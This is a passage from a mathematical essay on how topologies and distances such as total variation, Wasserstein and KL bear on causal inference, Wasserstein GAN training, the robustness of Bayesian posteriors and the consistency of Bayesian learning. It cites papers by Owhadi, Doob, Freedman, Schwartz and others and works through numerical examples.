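*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) applies the same correspondence to experiments. In its models, each yes-or-no variable is a function of other variables and random noise. Such a model determines what happens under every intervention, and also *counterfactuals*, such as whether a patient who recovered with a drug would have recovered without it. Ibeling and Icard show that a learner with samples from every conceivable experiment can verify a hypothesis about the results exactly when the hypothesis is open in the weak topology.

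Even so, experiments usually leave counterfactuals undetermined. Suppose half of all patients recover with the drug and half recover without it. The drug might do nothing, or it might save 10% of patients and prevent another 10% from recovering. Every trial would give the same results either way. Experiments do settle every counterfactual in some cases, such as models with no randomness, but Ibeling and Icard prove that these cases form a *meager* set, a countable union of nowhere dense sets. A meager set here contains no nonempty open set, so no assumption strong enough to justify arbitrary counterfactual inferences from experiments is verifiable.

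With finitely many yes-or-no variables, weak convergence and TV convergence coincide, so the obstacle does not come from a poor choice of distance. The result also does not rule out learning about causes. An assumption that cannot be verified may still be refutable, such as the assumption that a coin is fair, and a researcher may have good reason to accept an unverifiable assumption from background knowledge.

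### Fitting a distribution by gradient descent

A generative model turns random noise into samples, such as images, and training adjusts its parameters in small steps to bring its distribution closer to that of the data. This works only if the measure of closeness changes when the parameters change slightly. In *Wasserstein GAN* (2017), Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou illustrated the problem with two parallel lines. Let $U$ be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. The data are points $(0,U)$ and the model produces points $(\theta,U)$, so the model matches the data when $\theta=0$.

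Earlier generative adversarial networks (GANs) trained a second network, the discriminator, to tell real samples from generated ones. With an optimal discriminator, this amounts to minimizing the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

For every $\theta\ne0$ the two lines don't overlap, so each distribution has twice the density of their average $M$ on its own line, and JS equals $\log2$. At $\theta=0$ JS drops to 0. Because JS is constant for $\theta\ne0$, its gradient there is zero and gradient descent doesn't change $\theta$. TV is also constant at 1 and KL is infinite, as with the small shift of a point mass. But $W_1=\lvert\theta\rvert$, so following its slope downward moves $\theta$ toward 0 from any distance.

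The advantage extends beyond lines. If two versions of a generator receive the same noise, their paired outputs form a coupling, so $W_1$ between the two versions is at most the average distance between paired outputs. That average is small if the parameters have barely changed and the generator responds smoothly to them.

To estimate $W_1$, Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a *critic*, a network trained to maximize the difference between its average output on real data and on generated data. They kept its weights within a fixed range, which makes it Lipschitz. If the critic could be any function with Lipschitz constant at most 1, and training found the best one, the difference would equal $W_1$.

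In practice, the training loss of a Wasserstein GAN is not close to $W_1$. Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin compared several ways of training the critic in *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?* (2019), and found that the method with the most accurate estimate of $W_1$ did not generate the best images. In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail* (2021), Stanczuk, Etmann, Kreusser and colleagues argued that the training loss is not a meaningful approximation of $W_1$ and that a better approximation would make the images worse. Fournier and Guillin's rates give one reason to expect a poor estimate. Training compares small batches of images with thousands of pixels each, and in so many dimensions two batches from the same distribution can be far apart in $W_1$. The parallel lines example is still a sound argument against JS, but it doesn't explain why Wasserstein GANs work.

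Critics of limited size form a class of test functions much smaller than the class of all Lipschitz functions. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017), Arora, Ge, Liang and colleagues showed that a learner can estimate the resulting distance from a number of samples roughly proportional to the number of parameters in the critic. But under this distance, a generator that only reproduces about that many memorized training images is also close to the true distribution.

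## How Bayes's rule responds to small changes in prior and model

The estimators in the previous section start from data alone. A Bayesian learner also starts from a *prior* $\pi$, a belief about which hypothesis is true before the data arrive. Each hypothesis $\theta$ gives the observed data some probability $L(\theta)$, its *likelihood*. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result so that it totals 1. The new belief, the *posterior*, gives a set $A$ of hypotheses the probability

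$$\pi_L(A)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[L\,1_A]}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_\pi L,$$

where $1_A$ equals 1 on $A$ and 0 elsewhere, and $Z$ is the probability that the learner gave the data beforehand. Dividing by $Z$ is what can turn a small error in the prior or the model into a large one.

### One update in total variation

Let $\pi'$ be a second prior, with data probability $Z'$, and let $L$ take values between 0 and 1. Fix a set $A$, write $c=\pi'_L(A)$, and consider the function $g=L\,(1_A-c)$. Its average under $\pi$ is $Z\,(\pi_L(A)-c)$, and its average under $\pi'$ is 0. The values of $g$ lie between $-c$ and $1-c$, so its range is at most 1, and its two averages differ by at most $\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi')$. Dividing by $Z$ bounds the change in the posterior probability of $A$. The same argument works with the priors exchanged, so

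$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi_L,\pi'_L)\le\frac{\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi')}{\max(Z,Z')} .$$

Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, gives this bound with $2/Z$ in place of $1/\max(Z,Z')$.

Suppose every hypothesis in the prior has likelihood 0.001. If we move 1% of the prior mass to a new hypothesis with likelihood 1, that hypothesis gets posterior probability $0.01/(0.01+0.99\times0.001)=0.91$, so 91% of the posterior has moved. The bound also gives 0.91, so it can't be improved in general.

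A small $Z$ does not by itself mean that the posterior is sensitive to the prior. A particular sequence of a thousand coin flips can be very improbable under every hypothesis about the coin, and multiplying all likelihoods by the same constant changes $Z$ but not the posterior. We should therefore divide $L$ by its maximum before using the bound, so that $Z$ is the average likelihood as a fraction of the maximum likelihood. For a parameter with a uniform prior between 0 and 1, and one reading with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01, this fraction is about 0.025 (unless the reading is near an end of the interval), so the update can magnify an error in the prior 40 times. With 100 such readings, it can do so 400 times.

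The upper bounds thus allow the posterior to become more sensitive to the prior as the data become more informative. In *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, Cvetković and Lie (2025) add lower bounds that also involve division by $Z$, and conclude that sensitivity in general will rise as $Z$ falls to zero.

### Weak convergence and steps in the likelihood

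A grid approximation to a continuous prior is at TV distance 1 from it, so the TV bound doesn't limit how far apart the two posteriors can be. But if the likelihood $L$ is bounded and continuous and $Z>0$, weak convergence of the priors implies weak convergence of the posteriors. Let $\pi_n$ converge weakly to $\pi$, and let $f$ be bounded and continuous. Then $fL$ is bounded and continuous, so $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_n}[fL]$ converges to $\mathbb{E}_\pi[fL]$ and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_n}L$ converges to $Z$. The posterior average of $f$ is the ratio of the two, and it converges because $Z$ isn't 0.

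If the likelihood has a step, a small change in the prior can cause a large change in the posterior. Let the prior put half its mass at 0 and half at ½, and let the likelihood be 0.01 below ½ and 1 from ½ upward. The posterior probability of ½ is then about 0.99. If the upper half of the prior moves to $\tfrac12-\tfrac1n$, both points have likelihood 0.01, so the posterior gives each of them probability ½ for every $n>2$, even though the priors converge weakly to the original one as $n$ grows. A step doesn't prevent the posteriors from converging if the limiting prior gives probability 0 to the point where the step occurs.

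Sprungk proves the same continuity for the Wasserstein distance, and a Lipschitz bound under stronger assumptions. If no two hypotheses are farther apart than $D$ and the likelihood is Lipschitz with constant $\ell$, then the $W_1$ distance between the posteriors is at most $(1+D\ell)^2/\min(Z,Z')^2$ times the distance between the priors. These results matter most when the unknown is a function, such as the conductivity of soil at every point of a site. A slight difference in overall variance can put two Gaussian priors on a space of functions at TV distance 1, even though the $W_1$ distance between them is small.

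### Changing the data

If a model $G$ predicts measurements from a parameter $\theta$, then recovering $\theta$ from noisy data $y=G(\theta)+\text{noise}$ is an *inverse problem*. By a standard that goes back to Hadamard in 1902, a problem is *well-posed* if it has exactly one solution, which depends continuously on the data. In 2010, Stuart applied this idea to Bayesian inference, with the posterior as the solution, and strengthened the continuity condition by requiring the posterior to be locally Lipschitz in the data under the Hellinger distance. This distance compares the square roots of two densities and has the same convergent sequences as TV.

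Latz (2019), in *On the well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems*, argues that it is enough for the posterior to be continuous in the data, even if it isn't Lipschitz. In one example, the data are the cube of a noisy reading, $y=(\theta+\text{noise})^3$, where $\theta$ and the noise are both standard normal. The posterior is normal with mean $\tfrac12\sqrt[3]{y}$ and variance ½. Changing $y$ from 0 to 0.000001 moves the mean by 0.005, which is 5,000 times the change in $y$, and this ratio grows without bound as the change shrinks. The posterior is still continuous in $y$, and it becomes Lipschitz in the data if the learner takes their cube root first.

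Latz's theorem assumes that, for each parameter, the likelihood is positive and continuous in the data. It also assumes that the likelihood is bounded above, for all data, by a function of the parameter alone whose prior average is finite. The posterior is then continuous in the data in TV distance, in Hellinger distance and under weak convergence. With finitely many measurements and Gaussian noise affecting each one, these assumptions hold for every prior and every measurable $G$, even if $G$ is software that nobody has analyzed.

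$G$ can have steps in $\theta$ without making the posterior jump as $y$ changes, because the prior stays fixed and the likelihood for each $\theta$ still varies smoothly with $y$. The posterior can jump if the likelihood has steps in $y$, as in one of Latz's numerical examples, where the likelihood depends on $y$ rounded down to a whole number and the posterior jumps whenever $y$ crosses a whole number.

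Without noise, whether a small change in the data $y$ produces a small change in the posterior depends on the choice of distance. If $G$ has a continuous inverse, the posterior is a point mass at $G^{-1}(y)$, which moves slightly when $y$ does. A small shift of a point mass is a small change in the weak topology and in $W_1$, but not in TV.

| What changes | Distance between posteriors | Assumptions | Result |
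|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | TV | $L\le1$ | Lipschitz, constant $1/Z$ |
| Prior | KL | $L\le1$, priors rule out the same events | at most the sum of the priors' two KL divergences, divided by $\min(Z,Z')$ |
| Prior | $W_1$ | bounded space, Lipschitz $L\le1$ | Lipschitz |
| Prior | weak, $W_1$ | $L$ bounded and continuous in $\theta$ | continuous |
| Log-likelihood | TV | both likelihoods at most 1 | at most the prior average of the absolute change, divided by $Z$ |
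| Data | TV, weak | Gaussian noise | continuous |
| Data | $W_1$ | Gaussian noise, prior average of $\lvert\theta\rvert$ finite | continuous |
| Data | weak, $W_1$ | no noise, $G$ has a continuous inverse | continuous, but not in TV |

### Bayesian brittleness

A model may also be slightly wrong about how the data arise. The log-likelihood bound in the table measures this error at the observed data. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2018) measures it over all the data that could have been observed, and reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion.

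Each hypothesis $\theta$ specifies a distribution $P_\theta$ for a single observation, and the learner estimates some feature of the true distribution, such as its mean. An altered model replaces each $P_\theta$ with a distribution less than $\alpha$ away in the Prokhorov metric, one of the metrics for weak convergence. The learner has $n$ observations, each known to within $\delta$. Suppose every $P_\theta$ gives every ball of radius $\delta$ a positive probability less than $\alpha$. Then, for every $n$ and every data set, some altered models give posterior estimates above or arbitrarily close to the highest value of the feature possible under the original prior, and others give estimates below or arbitrarily close to the lowest. The same result holds with TV in place of the Prokhorov metric if the feature is the probability of a fixed event, the hypotheses form a compact space and $P_\theta$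 varies continuously with $\theta$.

The altered models sharply lower the density of $P_\theta$ around an observation. In one example the prior on $\theta$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and hypotheses near 1 predict observations near 1. The only observation is 0.5, and by symmetry the posterior estimate of the mean is ½. The altered model multiplies the density of every hypothesis below 0.999 by $10^{-9}$ in a window of width 0.001 around 0.5. This moves no $P_\theta$ by more than 0.001 in TV. But an observation known precisely enough to lie inside the window is now almost impossible under those hypotheses, so about 99.9% of the posterior goes to the hypotheses above 0.999, and the estimated mean is close to 1.

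This does not conflict with Sprungk's bound, because the log-likelihood has changed by about 21 for nearly every hypothesis. The one-step bound also explains the condition on $\alpha$. If we treat the hypothesis and one observation as a joint outcome, then learning that the observation fell in a ball $B$ is an update whose likelihood is 1 on $B$ and 0 elsewhere. Altering the model by $\alpha$ in TV therefore changes the posterior by at most $\alpha/P(B)$. This bound is below 1, and therefore informative, only if $P(B)>\alpha$, but the brittleness theorem requires the opposite.

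Specifying the prior in more detail doesn't help either. Suppose the learner fixes the prior distribution of the first $k$ moments (the averages of $x, x^2, \ldots, x^k$) of an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, and leaves the rest of the prior open. Every attainable set of values for these moments belongs to some distribution on at most $k+1$ points. If the data contain $k+2$ distinct, precisely measured values, that distribution gives probability zero to at least one of them, so the data rule it out. Choosing which distributions are ruled out this way can bring the posterior mean as close to 0 or to 1 as one likes.

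### Must the altered model be fixed in advance?

Owhadi and colleagues answer the objection that nobody would cut a hole in a model exactly where the data later fall by noting that robust Bayesian analysis always involves finding the worst prior given the data, so the objection would rule out the whole method. They also try forbidding deep holes. In their example, the feature is the probability of exceeding ¾, and its expected value before the data is at most ½. If all the distributions must give the data the same probability, the bound stays at ½, but the learner learns nothing. If these probabilities may differ from a reference value by up to a factor of 2 either way, the bound rises to 0.8, and with a factor of 10 it rises to 0.99. If the limit is a factor of 1.1 for each observation, the bound reaches 0.87 after ten observations.

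The reply does better if we average over the data. Let $P$ and $Q$ be two joint distributions of hypothesis and data. Draw data from $P$, then draw a hypothesis from $Q$'s posterior for those data, and call the resulting joint distribution $M$. The average TV between the two posteriors, for data from $P$, equals $\mathrm{TV}(P,M)$. $M$ and $Q$ differ only in how the data arise, so $\mathrm{TV}(M,Q)\le\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$, and the triangle inequality gives

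$$\text{average posterior change}\le 2\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

If every $P_\theta$ changes by at most $\alpha$ in TV, the joint distribution of the hypothesis and $n$ independent observations changes by at most $n\alpha$, and the posterior changes by at most $2n\alpha$ on average. With $\alpha=0.001$ and ten observations, the bound on the posterior is 0.02. With a thousand observations it exceeds 1, the largest possible TV distance, so it gives no information. The bound is therefore useful only when $n$ is well below $1/\alpha$.

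If only the prior changes, by $\rho$ in total variation, the posterior changes by at most $2\rho$ on average over hypotheses drawn from the prior, for any amount of data. Owhadi and Scovel (2016), in *Qualitative Robustness in Bayesian Inference*, instead fix the true hypothesis, choose the altered prior without looking at the data, and let the number of observations $n$ grow. They call inference *qualitatively robust* if a small enough change in the prior keeps the two posteriors close with high probability once $n$ is large.

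Under total variation, a small change in the prior can cause a large change in the posterior. Take a prior with mass 0.001 near the true hypothesis and the rest far away, and move that 0.001 elsewhere. With enough data, and under conditions that belong to the theory of many updates, the original posterior concentrates near the truth, but the altered posterior never can because its prior has no mass there. On the whole real line, this problem remains even if the prior is spread over every hypothesis, because some intervals far from 0 have arbitrarily little mass. On a bounded interval, such a prior gives some robustness. For example, keeping the posteriors within 0.01 of each other on the interval from 0 to 1 requires the change in the prior to be below about 0.04, which is one divided by the number of balls of radius 0.02 needed to cover the interval.

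A change that is small in TV is also small in the Prokhorov metric, so robustness fails there too. Robustness holds under KL, because removing all prior mass from the neighborhood of the truth would make the KL divergence from the original prior to the altered one infinite. Owhadi and Scovel point out that this result is hard to use in practice. The standard simulation methods for computing posteriors are guaranteed to converge in TV at best, so a learner who uses an approximate posterior as the next prior has no general guarantee of robustness.

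### Rounded and noisy data

Real instruments record finitely many digits. The brittleness theorem allows for this through $\delta$, but requires the recorded values to be improbable enough. Suppose the observations are roughly uniform between 0 and 1 and the model may be wrong by 0.001 in TV. If they are recorded to four decimals, each value has probability about 0.0001, and an alteration to the model can remove all of it. With two decimals, the probability is about 0.01, and an alteration can remove at most a tenth of it. If no recorded value repeats, the likelihood of each hypothesis then changes by at most about 11% in total, because the alterations at all the values together must stay within 0.001. Values repeat as data accumulate, so rounding protects the learner only when the amount of data is moderate. If one value occurs 100 times, the alteration can multiply the likelihood by $0.9^{100}$,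 or about 0.00003.

Measurement noise can also limit how much a small change in the model affects the posterior. Suppose each reading is the quantity plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, and the learner knows the noise distribution exactly. The noise density is never above 4, so changing $P_\theta$ by 0.001 in TV changes the density of readings by at most 0.004 at any point. Where that density is about 1, each reading's likelihood changes by at most about 0.4%, however many decimals the instrument records. Owhadi and colleagues find that as the noise grows, the range of possible posterior values shrinks back to the range of prior values, and they call it paradoxical that extra measurement error should reduce uncertainty. But the learner also learns less from noisier data. The protection depends entirely on the noise model being right. If the distribution of the readings themselves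 may be wrong by 0.001 in TV, the error can remove the probability from a small interval around an observed reading, and the noise no longer prevents large changes in the posterior.

### Conditioning on being near the data

In *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening* (2019), Miller and Dunson proposed a remedy that allows for the model being only approximately right. Their *coarsened posterior* conditions on the event that the empirical distribution of draws from the model is within some distance $r$ of the empirical distribution of the observed data, whereas the ordinary posterior conditions on the event that the draws equal the data.

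The likelihood of $\theta$ is now the probability that draws from $P_\theta$ land within $r$ of the data. If the distance is $W_1$, then as $n$ grows $Z$ tends to the prior probability that $P_\theta$ is within $r$ of the true distribution, instead of falling to zero. For example, let $P_\theta$ be a bell curve of fixed width centered at $\theta$, with a uniform prior on $\theta$ between 0 and 1 and $r=0.05$. $W_1$ between two of these curves is the distance between their centers, so $Z$ tends to 0.1 unless the true center is near an end of the interval. By the one-step bound, changing the prior by 0.001 in TV then changes the coarsened posterior by at most about 0.01, even with unlimited data. A narrow hole in $P_\theta$ also has little effect, because the removed mass only has to move a short way. However, the learner can only locate the center to within 0.05, no matter how much data it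 sees.

If the distance is KL and $r$ is random, with an exponential distribution of mean $1/a$, the coarsened posterior can be approximated by the prior times the likelihood raised to the power $a/(a+n)$. With $a=100$, ten thousand observations count as 99, which limits how fast many small errors in the model accumulate. But the approximation still uses the likelihood at the observed points, so it doesn't protect against a model whose likelihood is far too low there. With a single observation the power is 0.99, so the factor of $10^{-9}$ in Owhadi and colleagues' example has almost its full effect.

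## Whether beliefs converge to the truth and to each other

The bounds on a single update get weaker as data accumulate, but a learner who keeps collecting data hopes that the prior will eventually stop mattering. A prior is *consistent* at a hypothesis $\theta$ if, as the number of independent draws from $P_\theta$ grows, the posterior converges weakly to the point mass at $\theta$ with probability 1. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, point out that this standard is lenient, because the weak topology has the fewest open sets of any natural choice. The theorems below assume that each hypothesis describes its data exactly, so they don't conflict with the brittleness results, which rely on small errors in that description.

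### Doob's theorem and its exceptions

Doob proved in 1949 that every prior is consistent at every hypothesis, except possibly those in a set to which the prior gives probability 0. This holds if different hypotheses give different distributions of data and the spaces involved satisfy mild conditions, which Euclidean space does.

Schwartz (1965) outlines the proof in *On Bayes Procedures*. Suppose $\theta$ is drawn from the prior and the data are then drawn from $P_\theta$. For any bounded function $f$ of $\theta$, the posterior average after $n$ observations is the best forecast of $f(\theta)$ from those observations. These forecasts form a *martingale*, meaning the expected value of the next forecast always equals the current one. Bounded martingales converge with probability 1, and here the limit is the best forecast from the whole infinite data set. The frequencies in an infinite data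 set determine $P_\theta$, and therefore $\theta$, so the limit is $f(\theta)$. Applying this argument to a countable list of functions then gives weak convergence.

The version of the theorem in *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) covers every function $f$ of $\theta$ with finite variance under the prior, even if $f$ is not continuous.

Doob's theorem is weak because it allows the learner to fail on any set of hypotheses to which the prior gives zero probability. If the prior puts all its probability on one hypothesis, the theorem holds, but the learner stays certain of that hypothesis whatever the data. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) argues that this only shows the prior was badly chosen, and that a well-chosen prior makes the guarantee cover a very large set of hypotheses. That is a good answer for most models with a few parameters, although even in these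 the learner can fail to converge to the truth when certain individual hypotheses are true.

Schwartz gives an example with $\theta$ between 1 and 2 and a uniform prior. Observations are uniform between 0 and 1 if $\theta=1$, and between 0 and $2/\theta$ if $\theta>1$. If the true $\theta$ is 1, every other $\theta$ has likelihood $(\theta/2)^n$ after $n$ observations, which is largest near 2. The posterior mean is 1.98 after 100 observations and tends to 2. This doesn't contradict Doob's theorem, because the prior gives $\theta=1$ probability 0. The learner still predicts well, because the uniform distribution between 0 and $2/1.98$ is close to the true one between 0 and 1.

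In *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963), Freedman concluded that Doob's result is fully satisfactory if the parameter is drawn from a known distribution. If the parameter is fixed and the prior is only a convenient way to compute estimates, a statistician needs to know which parameter values are exceptions to the result.

### When the prior must cover the truth in KL

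For a coin or an ordinary die, a prior is consistent at exactly the hypotheses in its support, meaning those whose every neighborhood has positive prior probability. Freedman showed that this fails for a die with infinitely many faces, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let $T$ be the distribution of the number of tosses needed to get the first head from a coin that lands heads with probability ¼, and let $R$ be the corresponding distribution for a coin that lands heads with probability ¾. Freedman constructed a prior that has $T$ in its support, but whose posterior converges to $R$ when $T$ is true.

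To build such a prior, let $T_m$ be $T$ restricted to outcomes of at most $m$ and rescaled. Its TV distance from $T$ is $(3/4)^m$. Give $R$ probability 0.001, and divide the rest among $T_1,T_2,\dots$ in proportion to $e^{-2^m}$. Every neighborhood of $T$, even in TV, then has positive prior probability. The largest of 100 observations is typically about 16, which rules out every $T_m$ with $m<16$. The remaining $T_m$ together have a prior probability of roughly $e^{-65{,}536}$. The likelihood of $R$ relative to $T$ falls by a factor of about $e^{-2.2}$ per observation, so after 100 observations it is around $e^{-220}$, which is still far larger. Nearly all of the posterior probability is therefore on $R$, and the imbalance grows with more data.

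KL divergence separates the two. $\mathrm{KL}(T\Vert R)$ is 2.2, but $\mathrm{KL}(T\Vert T_m)$ is infinite for every $m$, because $T_m$ rules out outcomes that $T$ allows. Let $P_0$ be the truth, and suppose that for every $\varepsilon>0$ the prior gives positive probability to the set of distributions $P$ with $\mathrm{KL}(P_0\Vert P)<\varepsilon$. Then, by Schwartz's theorem, the posterior probability of every weak neighborhood of $P_0$ tends to 1, with probability 1.

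To see why, divide every likelihood by that of the truth, and call the result $R_n(P)$. The posterior probability of a set $B$ is then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[R_n\,1_B]}{\mathbb{E}_\pi R_n}.$$

By the law of large numbers, $\tfrac1n\log R_n(P)$ tends to $-\mathrm{KL}(P_0\Vert P)$. Hypotheses with $\mathrm{KL}(P_0\Vert P)<\varepsilon$ therefore keep the denominator above $e^{-2\varepsilon n}$ once $n$ is large. Let $B$ be everything outside a weak neighborhood of $P_0$. There are finitely many bounded functions such that, for each hypothesis in $B$, the average of at least one of them differs from its true average by at least a fixed amount. Sample averages can detect this difference with an error probability of at most a constant times $e^{-rn}$, for some $r>0$, so the numerator shrinks at nearly the same rate. The ratio therefore tends to 0 if $\varepsilon$ is chosen well below $r/2$.

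The KL condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the weights on $T_m$ were proportional to $2^{-m}$ instead, the hypotheses that survive 100 observations would have a prior probability near $2^{-15}$, far above $e^{-220}$, and the posterior would converge to $T$. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) gives other models in which no prior meets the condition but the posterior is still consistent.

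### From weak consistency to total variation

The numerator in Schwartz's argument shrinks because a test can distinguish the true distribution from all the hypotheses in $B$ at once. No such test exists when $B$ contains every distribution outside a TV neighborhood of the uniform distribution, because the test would have to detect stripes of every width. Barron, Schervish and Wasserman (1999) use the lack of such a test to construct a counterexample in *The Consistency of Posterior Distributions in Nonparametric Problems*.

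The true distribution is uniform between 0 and 1. The prior puts half its probability on a family of smooth densities with a parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The density with parameter $\theta$ has KL divergence $\theta$ from the truth, and the prior density of $\theta$ is proportional to $e^{-1/\theta}$, so Schwartz's condition holds. The other half of the probability is on striped densities, which are grouped into levels. Each density at level $N$ splits the interval into $2N^2$ equal cells and equals 2 on $N^2$ of them and 0 on the rest. Level $N$ has total probability proportional to $1/N^2$, shared equally among all the densities at that level. Every striped density is at TV distance ½ from the truth.

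If all $n$ observations fall on filled cells, a striped density has likelihood $2^n$, compared with 1 for the truth. At fine levels, about one choice in $2^n$ achieves this, so the average likelihood at each such level is close to 1. Adding up the levels from about $n$ upward gives the striped half a total of order $1/n$. In the smooth half, densities near the truth have little prior probability and the others fit badly, so at infinitely many sample sizes its total is at most of order $e^{-2\sqrt n}$. With 10,000 observations, the smooth half's total is this small with probability at least ½, and the totals are then about 0.00005 for the striped half and $e^{-200}$ for the smooth half. Nearly all the posterior probability is then at TV distance ½ from the truth. The posterior still converges weakly to the truth, because the stripes that dominate it get finer as $n$ grows.

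Barron and colleagues restore consistency by also limiting how much prior probability goes to rough densities. For each $n$, there must be a set $F_n$ of densities whose complement has exponentially small prior probability. There must also be a collection of at most $e^{cn}$ upper envelopes, functions with integrals barely greater than 1, such that every density in $F_n$ lies below at least one of them. If these requirements and the KL condition hold, with $c$ small enough for the size of the neighborhood, the posterior probability of every Hellinger neighborhood of the truth tends to 1. The same is true for TV neighborhoods.

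In the counterexample, level $N$ contains about $4^{N^2}$ densities, so $F_n$ can include only levels up to order $\sqrt n$. The higher levels together have prior probability of order $1/\sqrt n$, which is much larger than the exponentially small probability the condition requires. The condition would hold if level $N$ had prior probability proportional to $e^{-N^2}$.

### Two meanings of "almost all"

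Inconsistency looks rare under Doob's theorem but normal under a theorem that Freedman proved in 1965. For the infinite die, Freedman's theorem says that the consistent pairs of truth and prior form a meager set in the weak topology. A meager set is a countable union of *nowhere dense* sets, and a set is nowhere dense if every nonempty open set contains a smaller nonempty open set that doesn't overlap it.

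Truncation gives an idea of why. We can take any prior, cut off every hypothesis at the same very large number, and move a tiny amount of probability to a rival hypothesis that isn't cut off, while barely changing the prior in the weak topology. But if the truth gives every number positive probability, the data eventually rule out all the truncated hypotheses, and the posterior goes to the rival. Inconsistent pairs therefore lie arbitrarily close to every pair. The argument depends on the topology, because in TV, cutting off all the hypotheses can move the prior by the maximum distance.

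Diaconis and Freedman report that some priors for the infinite die are consistent at every truth. One of them breaks a stick of length 1 at a uniformly random point, assigns the first piece to face 1, breaks the remainder in the same way for face 2, and so on. They also report that some prior of this general type lies weakly close to any given prior. But related priors can fail in similar problems. If a statistician measures an unknown quantity with symmetric noise of unknown shape, and uses a related prior for that shape, the estimate can end up near one of two wrong values, $\gamma$ or $-\gamma$, each about half the time, even though the sample mean and median both converge to the right answer. *Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions* suggests that such examples may overemphasize cases where Bayesian estimation fails.

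Philosophers disagree about what the topological results mean for rational belief. In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) considers a learner who sees an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s one digit at a time and has to judge whether the whole sequence is periodic. The learner is open-minded if, whatever the data so far, some continuation would raise the probability of "periodic" to at least ½ and another would lower it below ½. Alternating between the two kinds of continuation forever produces a sequence on which the learner never stops changing its mind. Belot shows that such sequences are topologically typical, meaning that all the others form a meager set. Yet the learner has to assign probability 0 to this failure. Belot grants that open-minded non-Bayesian methods also fail on typical sequences, but he objects that a Bayesian learner cannot admit that it might fail.

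One weakness in this charge is that topologically typical events need not be likely. The sequences of coin tosses in which the frequency of heads tends to ½ form a meager set, because any finite beginning can continue with a run of heads long enough to push the frequency above 0.9. But a fair coin produces a sequence in this set with probability 1, so anyone who took meager sets to be improbable would have to reject the law of large numbers. The Bayesian's certainty also concerns only the infinite limit, and a Bayesian can give a substantial probability to still being wrong after a million observations.

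Other replies accept more of the criticism. *Pride and Probability* (2024) identifies several classes of problems in which convergence to the truth is topologically typical, but shows that every sufficiently complex class contains problems in which it isn't. *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* separates the probabilistic notion of smallness from the topological one. Belot is right that Doob's theorem can't reassure anyone who doubts the prior, because the prior determines which exceptions count as negligible. Schwartz's condition is more useful for reassuring such a person, because a statistician can check it for a particular truth.

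### Agreement about the future

Two learners may care more about what they will observe next than about which hypothesis is true. Let $P$ and $Q$ be beliefs about an entire infinite sequence of observations. $P$ is *absolutely continuous* with respect to $Q$ if every event with probability 0 under $Q$ also has probability 0 under $P$. Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962 that, under this condition, the TV distance between the two forecasts of all future observations, given the same past, tends to 0 with $P$-probability 1 as observations accumulate. This is called *strong merging*.

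The proof uses the ratio $r_n$ between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ gave to the first $n$ observations. Absolute continuity makes $r_n$ converge to a positive limit $r$, with $P$-probability 1. Given these observations, the ratio between the two beliefs about the rest of the sequence is $r/r_n$, and the TV distance between them is half the average of $\lvert r/r_n-1\rvert$ under $Q$. This distance tends to 0 as the observations determine $r$ more and more closely.

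A Bayesian whose prior gives the true distribution $P$ any positive probability $w$ meets the absolute continuity condition, because $Q$ then gives every event at least $w$ times its true probability. Conversely, *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for strong merging. Like Doob's theorem, the result describes what a forecaster expects under their own beliefs. In the Bayesian reading given by *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023), the forecaster with belief $P$ expects the two forecasts to converge. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains that both forecasters expect this if absolute continuity holds in both directions.

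### A fair coin and a uniform prior

Suppose a coin is fair, and a learner starts with a uniform prior over its probability of heads. After $n$ tosses with $h$ heads, the learner gives heads on the next toss a probability of

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2},$$

which tends to ½ with probability 1. But the learner gives probability 0 to the event that the frequency of heads tends to exactly ½, and no finite number of tosses changes this. The true probability of the event is 1. The TV distance between the learner's forecast of the infinite future and the true distribution is therefore 1 forever.

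The quality of the forecast depends on how far ahead it reaches. The table assumes that the learner has seen 10,000 tosses, exactly half of them heads.

| Tosses ahead | TV distance from the truth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.80 |
| all | 1 |

The learner's remaining uncertainty about the bias hardly affects the forecast of the next hundred tosses, but it accounts for most of the variation in the predicted number of heads over a million tosses. An infinite sequence of tosses determines the bias exactly, so the total variation (TV) distance between two forecasts of the whole sequence equals the TV distance between the two beliefs about the bias. The posterior has a density, so its TV distance from the point mass at ½ stays at 1, even though the posterior converges weakly to that point mass.

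Giving the value ½ a prior probability of 0.01 fixes this for a fair coin. After 10,000 tosses, half of them heads, the posterior probability of ½ is about 0.45, so the distance over the infinite future is 0.55. After a million tosses, again half heads, the distance is 0.11. But a prior can give positive probability to only countably many values, so the same failure remains for nearly every other bias.

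Two learners can also agree without either being close to the truth in this sense. If one has a uniform prior and the other has a prior with density $2\theta$, their posteriors approach each other in TV as they see more tosses of the fair coin. Their forecasts of the whole future merge, but both forecasts stay at distance 1 from the true distribution.

### What games and sequence prediction require

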